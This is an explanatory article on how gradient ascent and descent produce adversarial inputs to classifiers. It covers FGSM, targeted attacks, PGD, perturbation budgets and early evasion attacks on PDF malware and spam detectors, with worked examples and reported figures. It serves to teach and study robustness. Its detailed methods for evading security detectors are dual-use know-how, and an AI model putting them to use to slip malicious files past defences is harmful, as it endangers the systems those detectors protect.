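# Gradient ascent and gradient descent as tools for finding adversarial inputs

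## Training and attacking with the same gradient

Gradient descent and gradient ascent both start from a point, work out how a quantity changes nearby, and take a small step, with descent lowering the quantity and ascent raising it. Machine learning mostly uses descent. Engineers train an image classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until the loss, a measure of its errors, becomes small. Since 2013 researchers have also applied the method to trained models, keeping the internal numbers fixed and adjusting the picture, usually by ascent, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The result is an adversarial input, which is an input altered within set limits so that a model misclassifies it. A person often can't see the change.

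### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function from an input x to a label. The input is a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses one number per pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The function also depends on a second list of numbers, the parameters θ, which in a neural network are the weights and biases of its layers. Training sets these parameters, and they stay fixed afterwards.

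From x and θ the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, so a further function, softmax, turns them into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, class i receives

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest.

The loss compares these probabilities with a label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The label y need not be the correct one, and targeted attacks set it to the label the attacker wants the model to predict.

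A two-class model is small enough to work through by hand. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a single score z is enough. The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the model predicts "positive" when z is above 0. In logistic regression, the simplest model of this kind, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, z = w·x + b. Let w = (1, −2, 3), b = 0 and x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), and let the true label be positive. Then z = 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the model predicts the correct label, but with a probability of only 0.599. The loss is log(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.513.

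### The gradient, and what it is a gradient of

The derivative of a function of one variable is its rate of change, which is approximately the change in the function divided by a small change in the variable. A function of many variables has one such rate for each variable, and the list of these rates is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Backpropagation computes the gradient of a neural network's loss by working backwards from the loss through the chain of operations and multiplying rates of change, so one pass gives the whole list. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, defines it as a way to get gradients with respect to each component in the chain. Her review slide then takes the weights as the variables, which is all that training needs, but the input picture is also a component of the chain, so backpropagation can compute the gradient with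 respect to the picture too.

In the example the chain is short. The loss changes with the score at the rate p − 1 = −0.401. The score changes with each weight at a rate equal to the matching input, and with each input at a rate equal to the matching weight. Hence

∇wL = −0.401 × x = (−0.201, −0.080, −0.040)

∇xL = −0.401 × w = (−0.401, 0.803, −1.204).

The first is the gradient that training uses. The second is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input while the parameters stay fixed. Both contain the factor −0.401 and differ only in the last multiplication. In a deep network, the two calculations share more steps, and continuing back to the pixels adds little work.

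### Two updates

Training repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇θL(θ, x, y),

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. An attack on the trained model repeats

x ← x + α∇xL(θ, x, y),

where α is again a step length. Two things have changed. The variable was θ and is now x, and the minus has become a plus. The model, the loss and the label are the same as before. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, puts it much the same way: training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss, and the attack adjusts the input data to maximise it, from the same backpropagated gradients. In their lecture notes Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write the pair as two optimisation problems, a minimum of the loss over θ and a maximum over a perturbation δ added to x. One practical difference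 hides behind the symmetry. Training has to find a single θ that suits a great many examples, while the attacker has one x to spoil and can start afresh on the next.

A training step on w with η = 1 subtracts ∇wL and gives w = (1.201, −1.920, 3.040). The score on the same x rises from 0.4 to 0.520 and the loss falls from 0.513 to about 0.466, so the model now assigns slightly more probability to the right answer.

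For the attack, we reset w to (1, −2, 3) and change x. Many attacks first apply the sign function to the gradient, which keeps only the sign of each coordinate. The signs of ∇xL are (−, +, −), so a sign step of 0.1 up the gradient gives x = (0.4, 0.3, 0). The score is now 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.2, the loss is 0.798, and the predicted label is wrong, although no coordinate moved by more than 0.1.

The word "sign" causes some confusion here because the plus or minus in front of the gradient, not the sign function, determines whether the attack climbs or descends. The sign function determines how the step is divided among the coordinates, and an attacker can use it in either direction. The same sign step taken downwards gives x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.2), with a score of 1.0 and a loss of 0.313, so the model does better on this input than on the original.

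Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the single upward sign step as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and logistic regression was one of their test cases. For a positive label, the input gradient has the same signs as −w. Mądry and colleagues show in their notes that, for a linear model, a sign step of size ε therefore shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here the shift is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which takes the score from 0.4 to −0.2. This example has only three inputs, whereas an image has one for every pixel. On images of handwritten 3s and 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic model had an error rate of 1.6%, which a sign step of 0.25 raised to 99%.

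Switching code from training to attack takes a line or two. Libraries track gradients for a model's weights by default, but for its input only on request. In the course slides *Gradient Ascent*, Athitsos therefore tells TensorFlow to "watch" the image, and Inkawhich's program sets a flag on the image for the same purpose. The rest of the code before the update could come from a training loop.

Raising the loss does not guarantee an error. In the two-class model, the label flips when the loss passes log 2, or 0.693, but with more classes no single loss value separates correct classifications from incorrect ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) concedes that a given increase in loss guarantees nothing, but defends gradient ascent by arguing that a misclassified input has, by definition, a larger loss than it would otherwise. That is too strong.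 Suppose the model gives the true class probability 0.4 and two rivals 0.3 each. It is right, with a loss of 0.916. If the true class rises to 0.45 and one rival takes the remaining 0.55, the model is wrong, with a loss of only 0.799. Ascent on cross-entropy is a sensible heuristic because it usually leads to errors, but the attacker has to run the model on the result to check. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) accordingly sometimes refers to a "candidate" adversarial image. The imperfect link between loss and error is also one reason to attack a loss other than cross-entropy.

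### Why a targeted attack goes back down

The attack described so far is untargeted, which means that any wrong label counts as a success. On a dataset with many similar classes, the resulting errors can be uninteresting. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, where an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label t. Kurakin et al. used the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so a dog might be labelled as an aeroplane.

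The attacker now wants the probability of t to rise, and the way to raise log p_t is to step up its gradient. But the cross-entropy for the label t is −log p_t, so a step up the one is a step down the other, and the update becomes

x ← x − α∇xL(θ, x, t).

The targeted attack subtracts the gradient, as training does, because its loss uses the target label t instead of the true label. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the untargeted attack as "undoing training" and the targeted attack as reducing the loss on a false training pair (x, t).

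| Procedure | What moves | Label in the loss | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | parameters θ | true label y | subtract the gradient |
| Untargeted attack | input x | true label y | add the gradient |
| Targeted attack | input x | chosen wrong label t | subtract the gradient |

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye attacks Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with the ordinary gradient-descent optimiser that TensorFlow provides for training. The optimiser adjusts a photograph of a cat, rather than the network's weights, to reduce the loss on the label "guacamole". That loss is 4.19 after ten steps and 0.009 after a hundred. By then the network classifies the cat as guacamole with high confidence, although no pixel has changed by more than 2/255 of its range.

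Athitsos's slides describe an attack with the same aim and call it gradient ascent. The network's output for the target class is named "gain" in the code, in contrast to "loss", and the program adds the gradient of this output to the image. The attack made the ResNet50V2 network predict the target label in 239 of 264 attempts. Both names are correct, because the target's probability goes up exactly when its cross-entropy goes down. "Ascent" and "descent" therefore mean little until the reader knows which quantity they refer to.

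In a two-class problem, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The only wrong label in the example is "negative", whose loss is log(1 + e^z), or 0.913 at the start. The input gradient of this loss is 0.599 × w = (0.599, −1.197, 1.796). Subtracting it moves x in the direction (−, +, −), as does adding the gradient for the true label, because the two gradients point in opposite directions and otherwise differ only in length. The sign step therefore reaches x = (0.4, 0.3, 0) in both attacks, lowering the wrong label's loss to 0.598 and raising the true label's loss to 0.798.

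With three classes, ascending the loss on the true label and descending the loss on a target label can give different attacks. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the position of the label. Suppose a model gives its classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct. Ascent on the true label pushes the logits in the direction (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), which lowers the true class and raises both others, the runner-up most. Descent on the third class pushes them in the direction (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9), which lowers the second class as well, because reducing its logit also makes the third class more probable. Backpropagation carries these different pushes back to the pixels, so the two attacks generally produce different images.

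Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks weaker than targeted ones and leave them out of their study. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack toward each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original. Because they study only targeted attacks, the label in their loss is the target class, so they write the fast gradient sign method with a minus sign where Goodfellow and colleagues use a plus.

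Other discrepancies in the literature are matters of loose naming. The standard iterated attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) justifies the name by describing the method as descent on the negative loss, but the paper's formula has a plus sign and increases the loss. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls FGSM a single iteration of gradient descent and describes PGD as minimising the loss, without specifying which label's loss it means. Readers can tell what an attack does from the label in the loss and the sign in front of the gradient, but not reliably from its name.

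### The budget

Without a limit on the change, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of guacamole. The limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to an input, measured in a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner list the three in common use:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
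- L0 is the number of coordinates that change at all.

The successful step in the logistic example measures 0.1 in L∞, 0.173 in L2 and 3 in L0, so "a budget of 0.1" would allow it under the first norm and rule it out under the second. All three norms are used to approximate visual similarity, but Carlini and Wagner say none of them measures it perfectly. Rotating a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice can produce a very large change in L∞.

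After each step, projection enforces the budget by moving the input to the nearest allowed point. For L∞, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. For L2, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε if it is longer. Images need a second clip to keep pixel values in their valid range. For example, with α = 0.1 and no sign function, a gradient step from the original x moves the third coordinate by 0.120, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.1. Clipping sets that coordinate to 0 and gives x = (0.460, 0.280, 0), with a score of −0.10. The label is still wrong, but by a smaller margin than with the sign step, because the first two coordinates moved by less than the budget allows.

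The damage an attack does depends heavily on ε. Inkawhich's tutorial runs the single upward sign step against a small network that reads handwritten digits, with pixels between 0 and 1. The network classifies 98.7% of 10,000 test images correctly with no attack, 90.6% at ε = 0.1, 55.8% at 0.2 and 16.5% at 0.3. The alterations start to show at about 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, though people can still read the digits. The three figures under attack are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Each is an upper bound on the accuracy under the strongest possible attack with the same ε, since a better attack might find errors that this one missed.

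### What the attacker can see

Computing ∇xL by backpropagation requires the network's architecture and parameters. An attacker who has both is working in the white-box setting. NIST defines this setting more broadly, adding knowledge of the training data and the settings of the training run, which are not needed to compute the gradient. NIST acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, but makes it because developers want to know how their system performs in the worst case. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of a commercial service does. NIST calls the cases in between, such as a known architecture with unknown parameters, "gray-box". An attacker with only query access cannot backpropagate through the model, and has to estimate the input gradient from the model's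 outputs, use the gradient of a substitute model, or search without a gradient.

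## The first gradient attacks in 2013

Research on evading classifiers began with spam. Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out how to do it optimally. The filter in their study scores each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. They assigned a cost to each change and used an integer program to find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. They proved that an attacker can closely approximate the weights of a linear classifier with continuous features just by sending it test messages. The attacker then needs to change only the feature whose weight is largest relative to its cost.

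Neither attack searched along a gradient or needed to, because a linear score has the same input gradient everywhere, namely its weights. With a curved boundary, the gradient changes from place to place, so it was reasonable to hope that evasion would be harder. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, recounts that Šrndić and Laskov proposed a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and supposed that nonlinear versions would withstand evasion.

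Researchers knew how to follow the input gradient of a nonlinear model, but they used it to interpret the model. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2001), Golland wanted to show medical researchers what a classifier had learned from scans of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in schizophrenia patients and healthy people. She looked for the small change of shape that would make one person's hippocampus more like those of the other group, with as little irrelevant change as possible. For two common kinds of classifier, this change was in the direction of the gradient. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues fixed a trained network's parameters and ran gradient ascent on a random image to find the pattern that most activates a chosen unit. In December 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did the same for ImageNet classes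 in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, starting from a blank image and raising one class's logit. They noted that training uses a similar procedure to adjust the weights instead of the image. These researchers all wanted results a person could interpret, whereas an attacker wants to disguise a particular input and has to keep the result close to it.

### Descent on a malware detector's score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, adapted Golland's technique into an attack. Their detector computes a score g(x), the discriminant function, and labels a file legitimate if the score is below 0 and malicious otherwise. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and tries to solve

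minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance suited to the application and d_max is the perturbation budget. Pushing g just below 0 would be enough to evade the detector. Biggio and colleagues ask for the lowest score the budget allows, because a defender can undo a bare crossing by shifting the threshold slightly.

In its plain form the search repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current x and scale it to length 1.
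2. Subtract t times this vector from x, where t is the step length.
3. If x is now farther than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the allowed region.
4. Stop once a step hardly lowers the score.

A gradient step followed by a projection is also the skeleton of the later PGD attack.

Descent on g alone can go astray. Training constrains g where there are training examples, and in empty regions its value is more or less accidental. The path downhill may enter such a region and come to rest at a low point where g is still positive. An attacker who works with a copy of the detector runs a further risk, since the copy and the original may disagree there. The full attack therefore minimises

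F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n files that the detector accepts as legitimate. The function k is largest when x equals xᵢ and decreases with distance at a rate controlled by h, so the sum is large where many legitimate files are close together. Raising λ moves the search more strongly towards these files.

A demonstration on handwritten digits shows the effect of this density term. The task was to turn a 3 into a 7 for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. With λ = 0, the score fell quickly, and the SVM classified an image as a 7 when it only faintly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the image became a visible blend of the two digits. This less direct path requires more changes to the image. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*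 (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up chapter, adds that the density term can also steer the search away from errors that do exist in empty regions, which matters most when the attacker can make only small changes.

### The test on PDF files

In the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files and split them evenly between training and testing five times. Each of the roughly 100 features was the number of times a particular keyword occurred in the file's structure. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. The budget d_max was therefore the number of keywords added. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set each one to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files and measured how many malicious files it missed.

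Linear SVMs missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keyword additions. A linear SVM's gradient is constant, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the cap of 100, and then moved to the next keyword. SVMs with a curved boundary took somewhat more additions to evade.

Biggio and colleagues then tested an attacker who did not know the detector's parameters. This attacker trained a substitute model, called a surrogate, on 100 files labelled by the target detector, ran gradient descent on the surrogate and submitted the result to the target. Evasion was only slightly less frequent than with full knowledge. Surrogates later became a standard way to attack models whose gradients the attacker cannot access.

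### When the score is flat

Neural networks looked much safer in the same test. With λ = 0, the descent stopped after a few steps for most malicious files without producing an input that evaded the detector.

The networks had one hidden layer and ended in g = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit for "malicious". By the chain rule, every coordinate of the gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when z = 0 but about 0.000045 when z = 10. The hidden units contribute similar factors. Scaling the gradient to length 1 restores the step's full length, but the score still barely falls, so the stopping rule ends the search.

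The density term also has a gradient, which gives the search a direction even where g is flat. With λ = 500, the attack evaded the networks far more often, so they had not become hard to fool. The same term hindered the attack on linear SVMs, where plain descent already had a direct path. According to *Wild Patterns*, Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack of Biggio and colleagues to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too, contrary to what they had earlier supposed.

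Four years on, Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied this kind of failure systematically. They attacked SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, whose score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

Each xᵢ is a support vector, a training example that the model has kept. It adds a bump to the score, upward or downward depending on its class yᵢ, and a larger γ makes the bumps narrower. Suppose two support vectors of opposite classes, both with weight αᵢ = 1, lie 3 units apart. Halfway between them, the slope of g is about 0.63 if γ = 1 and about 0.00000001 if γ = 10. When the slope is that small, an attack that starts near one class can get stuck before it reaches the other. In a two-dimensional example, Han and Rubinstein also found paths that moved away from the boundary, because a step can make an input less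 like its own class without making it more like another.

The attack's success rate fell abruptly as γ increased. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack had 30 steps to turn a 1 into a 2. It succeeded every time at γ = 0.05, 90.1% of the time at 0.1, 36.3% at 0.125 and 1.5% at 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered digits never fell below 98.6% over this range. Turning a 2 into a 1 was harder and succeeded only 17% of the time at γ = 0.05. The attack always worked against linear SVMs.

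Han and Rubinstein's second attack weakens their conclusion that a careful choice of γ makes an SVM more robust without sacrificing accuracy. With ten classes, descent on the leading class's score can also lower the runner-up's score, so that the order never changes. To avoid this, they descended on the ratio of the leading score to the runner-up's. At γ = 0.5, this raised the success rate on MNIST from about 24% to 100%, with an average change about the same size as in the successful plain attacks. Plain descent had therefore missed nearby adversarial inputs for about three-quarters of the digits. On a second set of digits, from US postal envelopes, the ratio raised success only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the runner-up's score there was negative. With only two classes, the ratio is constant and the method cannot run, so they could not test the 1.5% figure against the stronger attack. When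 adversarial inputs exist but the gradient is useless for finding them, the problem is now called gradient masking, and it later misled many designers of defences.

### The smallest change that yields a chosen label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the subject from computer vision rather than malware detection. A tiny change to a photograph does not normally change what it shows, and people assumed that a network that classified new photographs well would also correctly classify slightly altered versions of its training images. Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption by searching for the nearest image that the network labelled differently. They called such images "adversarial examples", coining the term. Biggio and colleagues had observed the phenomenon independently, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion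 Attacks* (2023) notes.

Given an image x and a chosen label l, the problem is to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f is the classifier's predicted label and r is the change. There is no budget, since the size of the change is now the thing to minimise. The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for a gradient method because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope. Szegedy and colleagues therefore moved it into the objective as a penalty:

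minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the prediction towards l. They solved this with L-BFGS, a descent method that uses the gradients of recent steps to estimate how the surface curves, which lets it choose better steps than following the gradient alone. The version they used also keeps each pixel within its allowed range.

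They found the remaining unknown, c, by a line search, solving the problem again for different values. They describe looking for the minimum c that succeeds, which looks like a slip. Because c multiplies the size of the change, the largest c that still works gives the smallest successful change. The logistic model with w = (1, −2, 3) and a score of 0.4 shows this, if its inputs have no limits. The nearest point on its boundary is 0.4/√14 = 0.107 away in L2, against 0.173 for the sign step that fooled it earlier. With c = 2 the solution moves only 0.070 and the label stays correct, while with c = 1 it moves 0.376, far past the boundary. The best value is just under 1.87, where the solution barely crosses. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the search only approximates the smallest change.

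The loss for the chosen label also avoids part of the trouble that Biggio and colleagues had with neural networks. When a two-class network is confident in the right answer, with z = 10, its output g changes with z at a rate of only 0.000045, while the cross-entropy for the wrong label, log(1 + e^z), changes at a rate of 0.99995. The last layer therefore no longer shrinks the gradient, though saturated hidden units can still shrink it on its way back to the pixels.

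Szegedy and colleagues report finding an adversarial input, hard to tell from the original by eye, for every image they tried on every network. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 were enough to make two small networks misclassify their entire training sets. On AlexNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, the average distortion for 64 images was only 0.0065, and the network classified all the examples they show as "ostrich". The most resistant model was a linear classifier trained under a very heavy penalty on large weights, which needed a distortion of 0.14 but also misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits.

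Random noise of the same size causes almost no errors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors on the training images of either small network, and at 0.3 the error rates were only 5% and 4.3%. At a standard deviation of 1 the digits were hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. The errors must therefore be due to the direction of the change rather than its size. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie in pockets so improbable that random sampling almost never hits one, although there is a pocket near virtually every image. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

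"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also gives an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the limits for all eight layers gives about 790,000. A small limit would have ruled out adversarial inputs, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

### Two aims, and what they mean for transfer

Both groups wrote the attack as a minimisation, although Szegedy and colleagues describe maximising the network's prediction error in their abstract. The attack by Biggio and colleagues is still untargeted, because lowering g for a malicious file raises the loss on its true label. The attack by Szegedy and colleagues is targeted.

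The larger difference is that Biggio and colleagues limit the size of the change and search for the most confident error within that limit, while Szegedy and colleagues choose the label and search for the smallest change that produces it. Knowing the smallest change also partly solves Biggio and colleagues' problem, because an input is safe within a given limit if its smallest harmful change exceeds that limit, provided the search has found the smallest change.

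The choice also affects whether an adversarial input fools a second model, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues first tested this with models trained on the same digits. Inputs made for one of the small networks caused an error rate of 6.6% on the other, and inputs made for the second caused 20.3% on the first. To find out whether the shared training images were responsible, they split MNIST's 60,000 training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but was trained on the second half. The table gives each network's error rate on altered test images, first with the smallest changes and then with the same changes enlarged to a distortion of 0.1.

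| Test images altered to fool | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, smallest change | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B, smallest change | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C, smallest change | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| No network (noise of 0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
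| No network (noise of 0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transfer only weakly to a network trained on different images, raising its error a few percentage points more than noise does. Enlarging the changes raises C's error on inputs made for A from 5.9% to 43%, while noise of the new size still causes under 3% error. A likely reason is that the smallest change moves an input just across one network's boundary, and another network's boundary is seldom in exactly the same place. Biggio and colleagues had sought inputs that were misclassified with confidence, to guard against a shifted threshold, and the same margin helps when the target is a different model. That may be part of why their surrogates, trained on only 100 files, worked nearly as well as the detector's own gradient.

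## From one large step to many small ones

In 2014 most explanations of adversarial inputs blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had imagined pockets of error scattered among ordinary images, each too small for random noise to hit. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks fail because they are too nearly linear, and that a linear model can be vulnerable without such pockets if its input has enough dimensions.

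### Small changes that add up

A sign step of size ε shifts a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. A photograph with 8 bits per value cannot record differences much smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore them. But if these differences all push a linear classifier's score in the same direction, they add up to a large change when there are enough inputs.

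Random noise has much less effect because most of it cancels. If every weight has size m and the noise moves each of the n inputs up or down by ε at random, the weighted sum typically shifts by about εm√n, which is √n times smaller than the shift from the sign step. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. Linearity can therefore explain the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found between adversarial changes and noise.

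Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that radial basis function (RBF) networks, which are strongly nonlinear, are less vulnerable. This evidence for blaming linearity is weaker than it seems, because a network can also withstand a gradient attack when its gradient is very small, as Han and Rubinstein later found with RBF SVMs.

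### The best step under each norm

If the loss is nearly linear around x, the attacker can calculate the best step instead of searching for it. Write g for the input gradient and δ for the change. To a first approximation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. Each term is therefore largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best change is

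δ = ε sign(g).

This is FGSM. Taking the sign of the gradient gives the exact solution of the linearised problem under this norm, though it can look like a crude rounding. In logistic regression, the solution is also exact for the true loss, because that loss depends only on a linear score.

Other norms lead to other steps. Under an L2 budget, the best change points along the gradient itself and has length ε. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and under an L1 budget it pays to spend everything on the coordinate with the steepest slope, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer changed only the most cost-effective feature. For the gradient (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1, the steps are:

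| Norm of the budget | Best step | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| L2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 |
| L1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

The gains are 0.1 times 7, 5 and 4, which are the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the general rule that the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, the norm that pairs with the one limiting the change. The L∞ step gains the most, but it measures 0.141 in L2 and 0.2 in L1, more than the other two budgets allow, so the ranking does not make L∞ attacks stronger in any useful sense.

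Goodfellow and colleagues tried the single sign step on several networks. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. The CIFAR-10 budget is hard to compare with later ones because the preprocessing had rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

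One calculation based on a straight-line approximation fooled most inputs, which is good evidence that the approximation holds over a useful distance. But it failed on about one digit in ten on the maxout network. Those digits may have had no adversarial input within the budget, or the approximation may have given the wrong perturbation.

### Where one step falls short

The linear formula includes the slope of the loss but not its curvature. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the single step is optimal up to an error of order ε². Halving a small budget ε therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. With a large budget, the step may be far from the best one.

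A small example shows how far. Suppose a change (a, b) raises the loss by

3a − 4b − 60a².

The gradient at the start is again (3, −4), and FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.1, −0.1). The predicted rise in loss is 0.7, but the actual rise is only 0.1 because the loss along a peaks at a = 0.025 and then falls. If the attacker instead takes four steps of 0.025 and recomputes the gradient before each one, the first step brings a to 0.025. The gradient along a is 0 there, so a stays put while b continues to −0.1. The loss rises by 0.4375 in total, the most that the budget allows.

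The loss can also rise faster than the gradient at the starting point predicts. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) used the path of an iterated attack to map the loss around images to which the researchers had added extra input dimensions. The loss could be flat at the image itself and curve sharply upwards a short distance away.

Kurakin and colleagues showed this shortfall on ImageNet by attacking Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images, with the budget ε measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, but increasing ε to 32 did almost no further damage. Accuracy fell towards zero only as ε approached 128, by which point the images were unrecognisable to people as well.

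To fix this, they repeated the sign step with α = 1 and clipped the image back into the budget after each step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. That was enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its range with a few steps to spare, but too few for it to cross from one edge to the other. This iterated FGSM beat the single step at budgets below 48.

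Repetition alone explains less of the improvement than one might expect. In their later ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues give these accuracies for normally trained Inception v3 networks, which classify about 78% of unaltered images correctly:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
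| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Taking many steps away from the true class worked little better than taking a single targeted step, while taking many steps towards the least likely class fooled the network almost every time. This is probably because the cross-entropy for an unlikely label, as in the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, has a large gradient even when the network gives the true label a high probability.

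### The PGD attack

Mądry and colleagues put the iterated attack in its standard form in 2017. Under an L∞ budget, the PGD attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α times the sign of this gradient.
4. Project the result back into the budget and the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check the model's prediction.

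An attacker can run this from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run produces an error. The method of Kurakin and colleagues differs mainly in that it starts at x itself. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the two methods are otherwise equivalent.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss, because it descends on the negative loss. The L∞ version uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so the word "gradient" is also imprecise.

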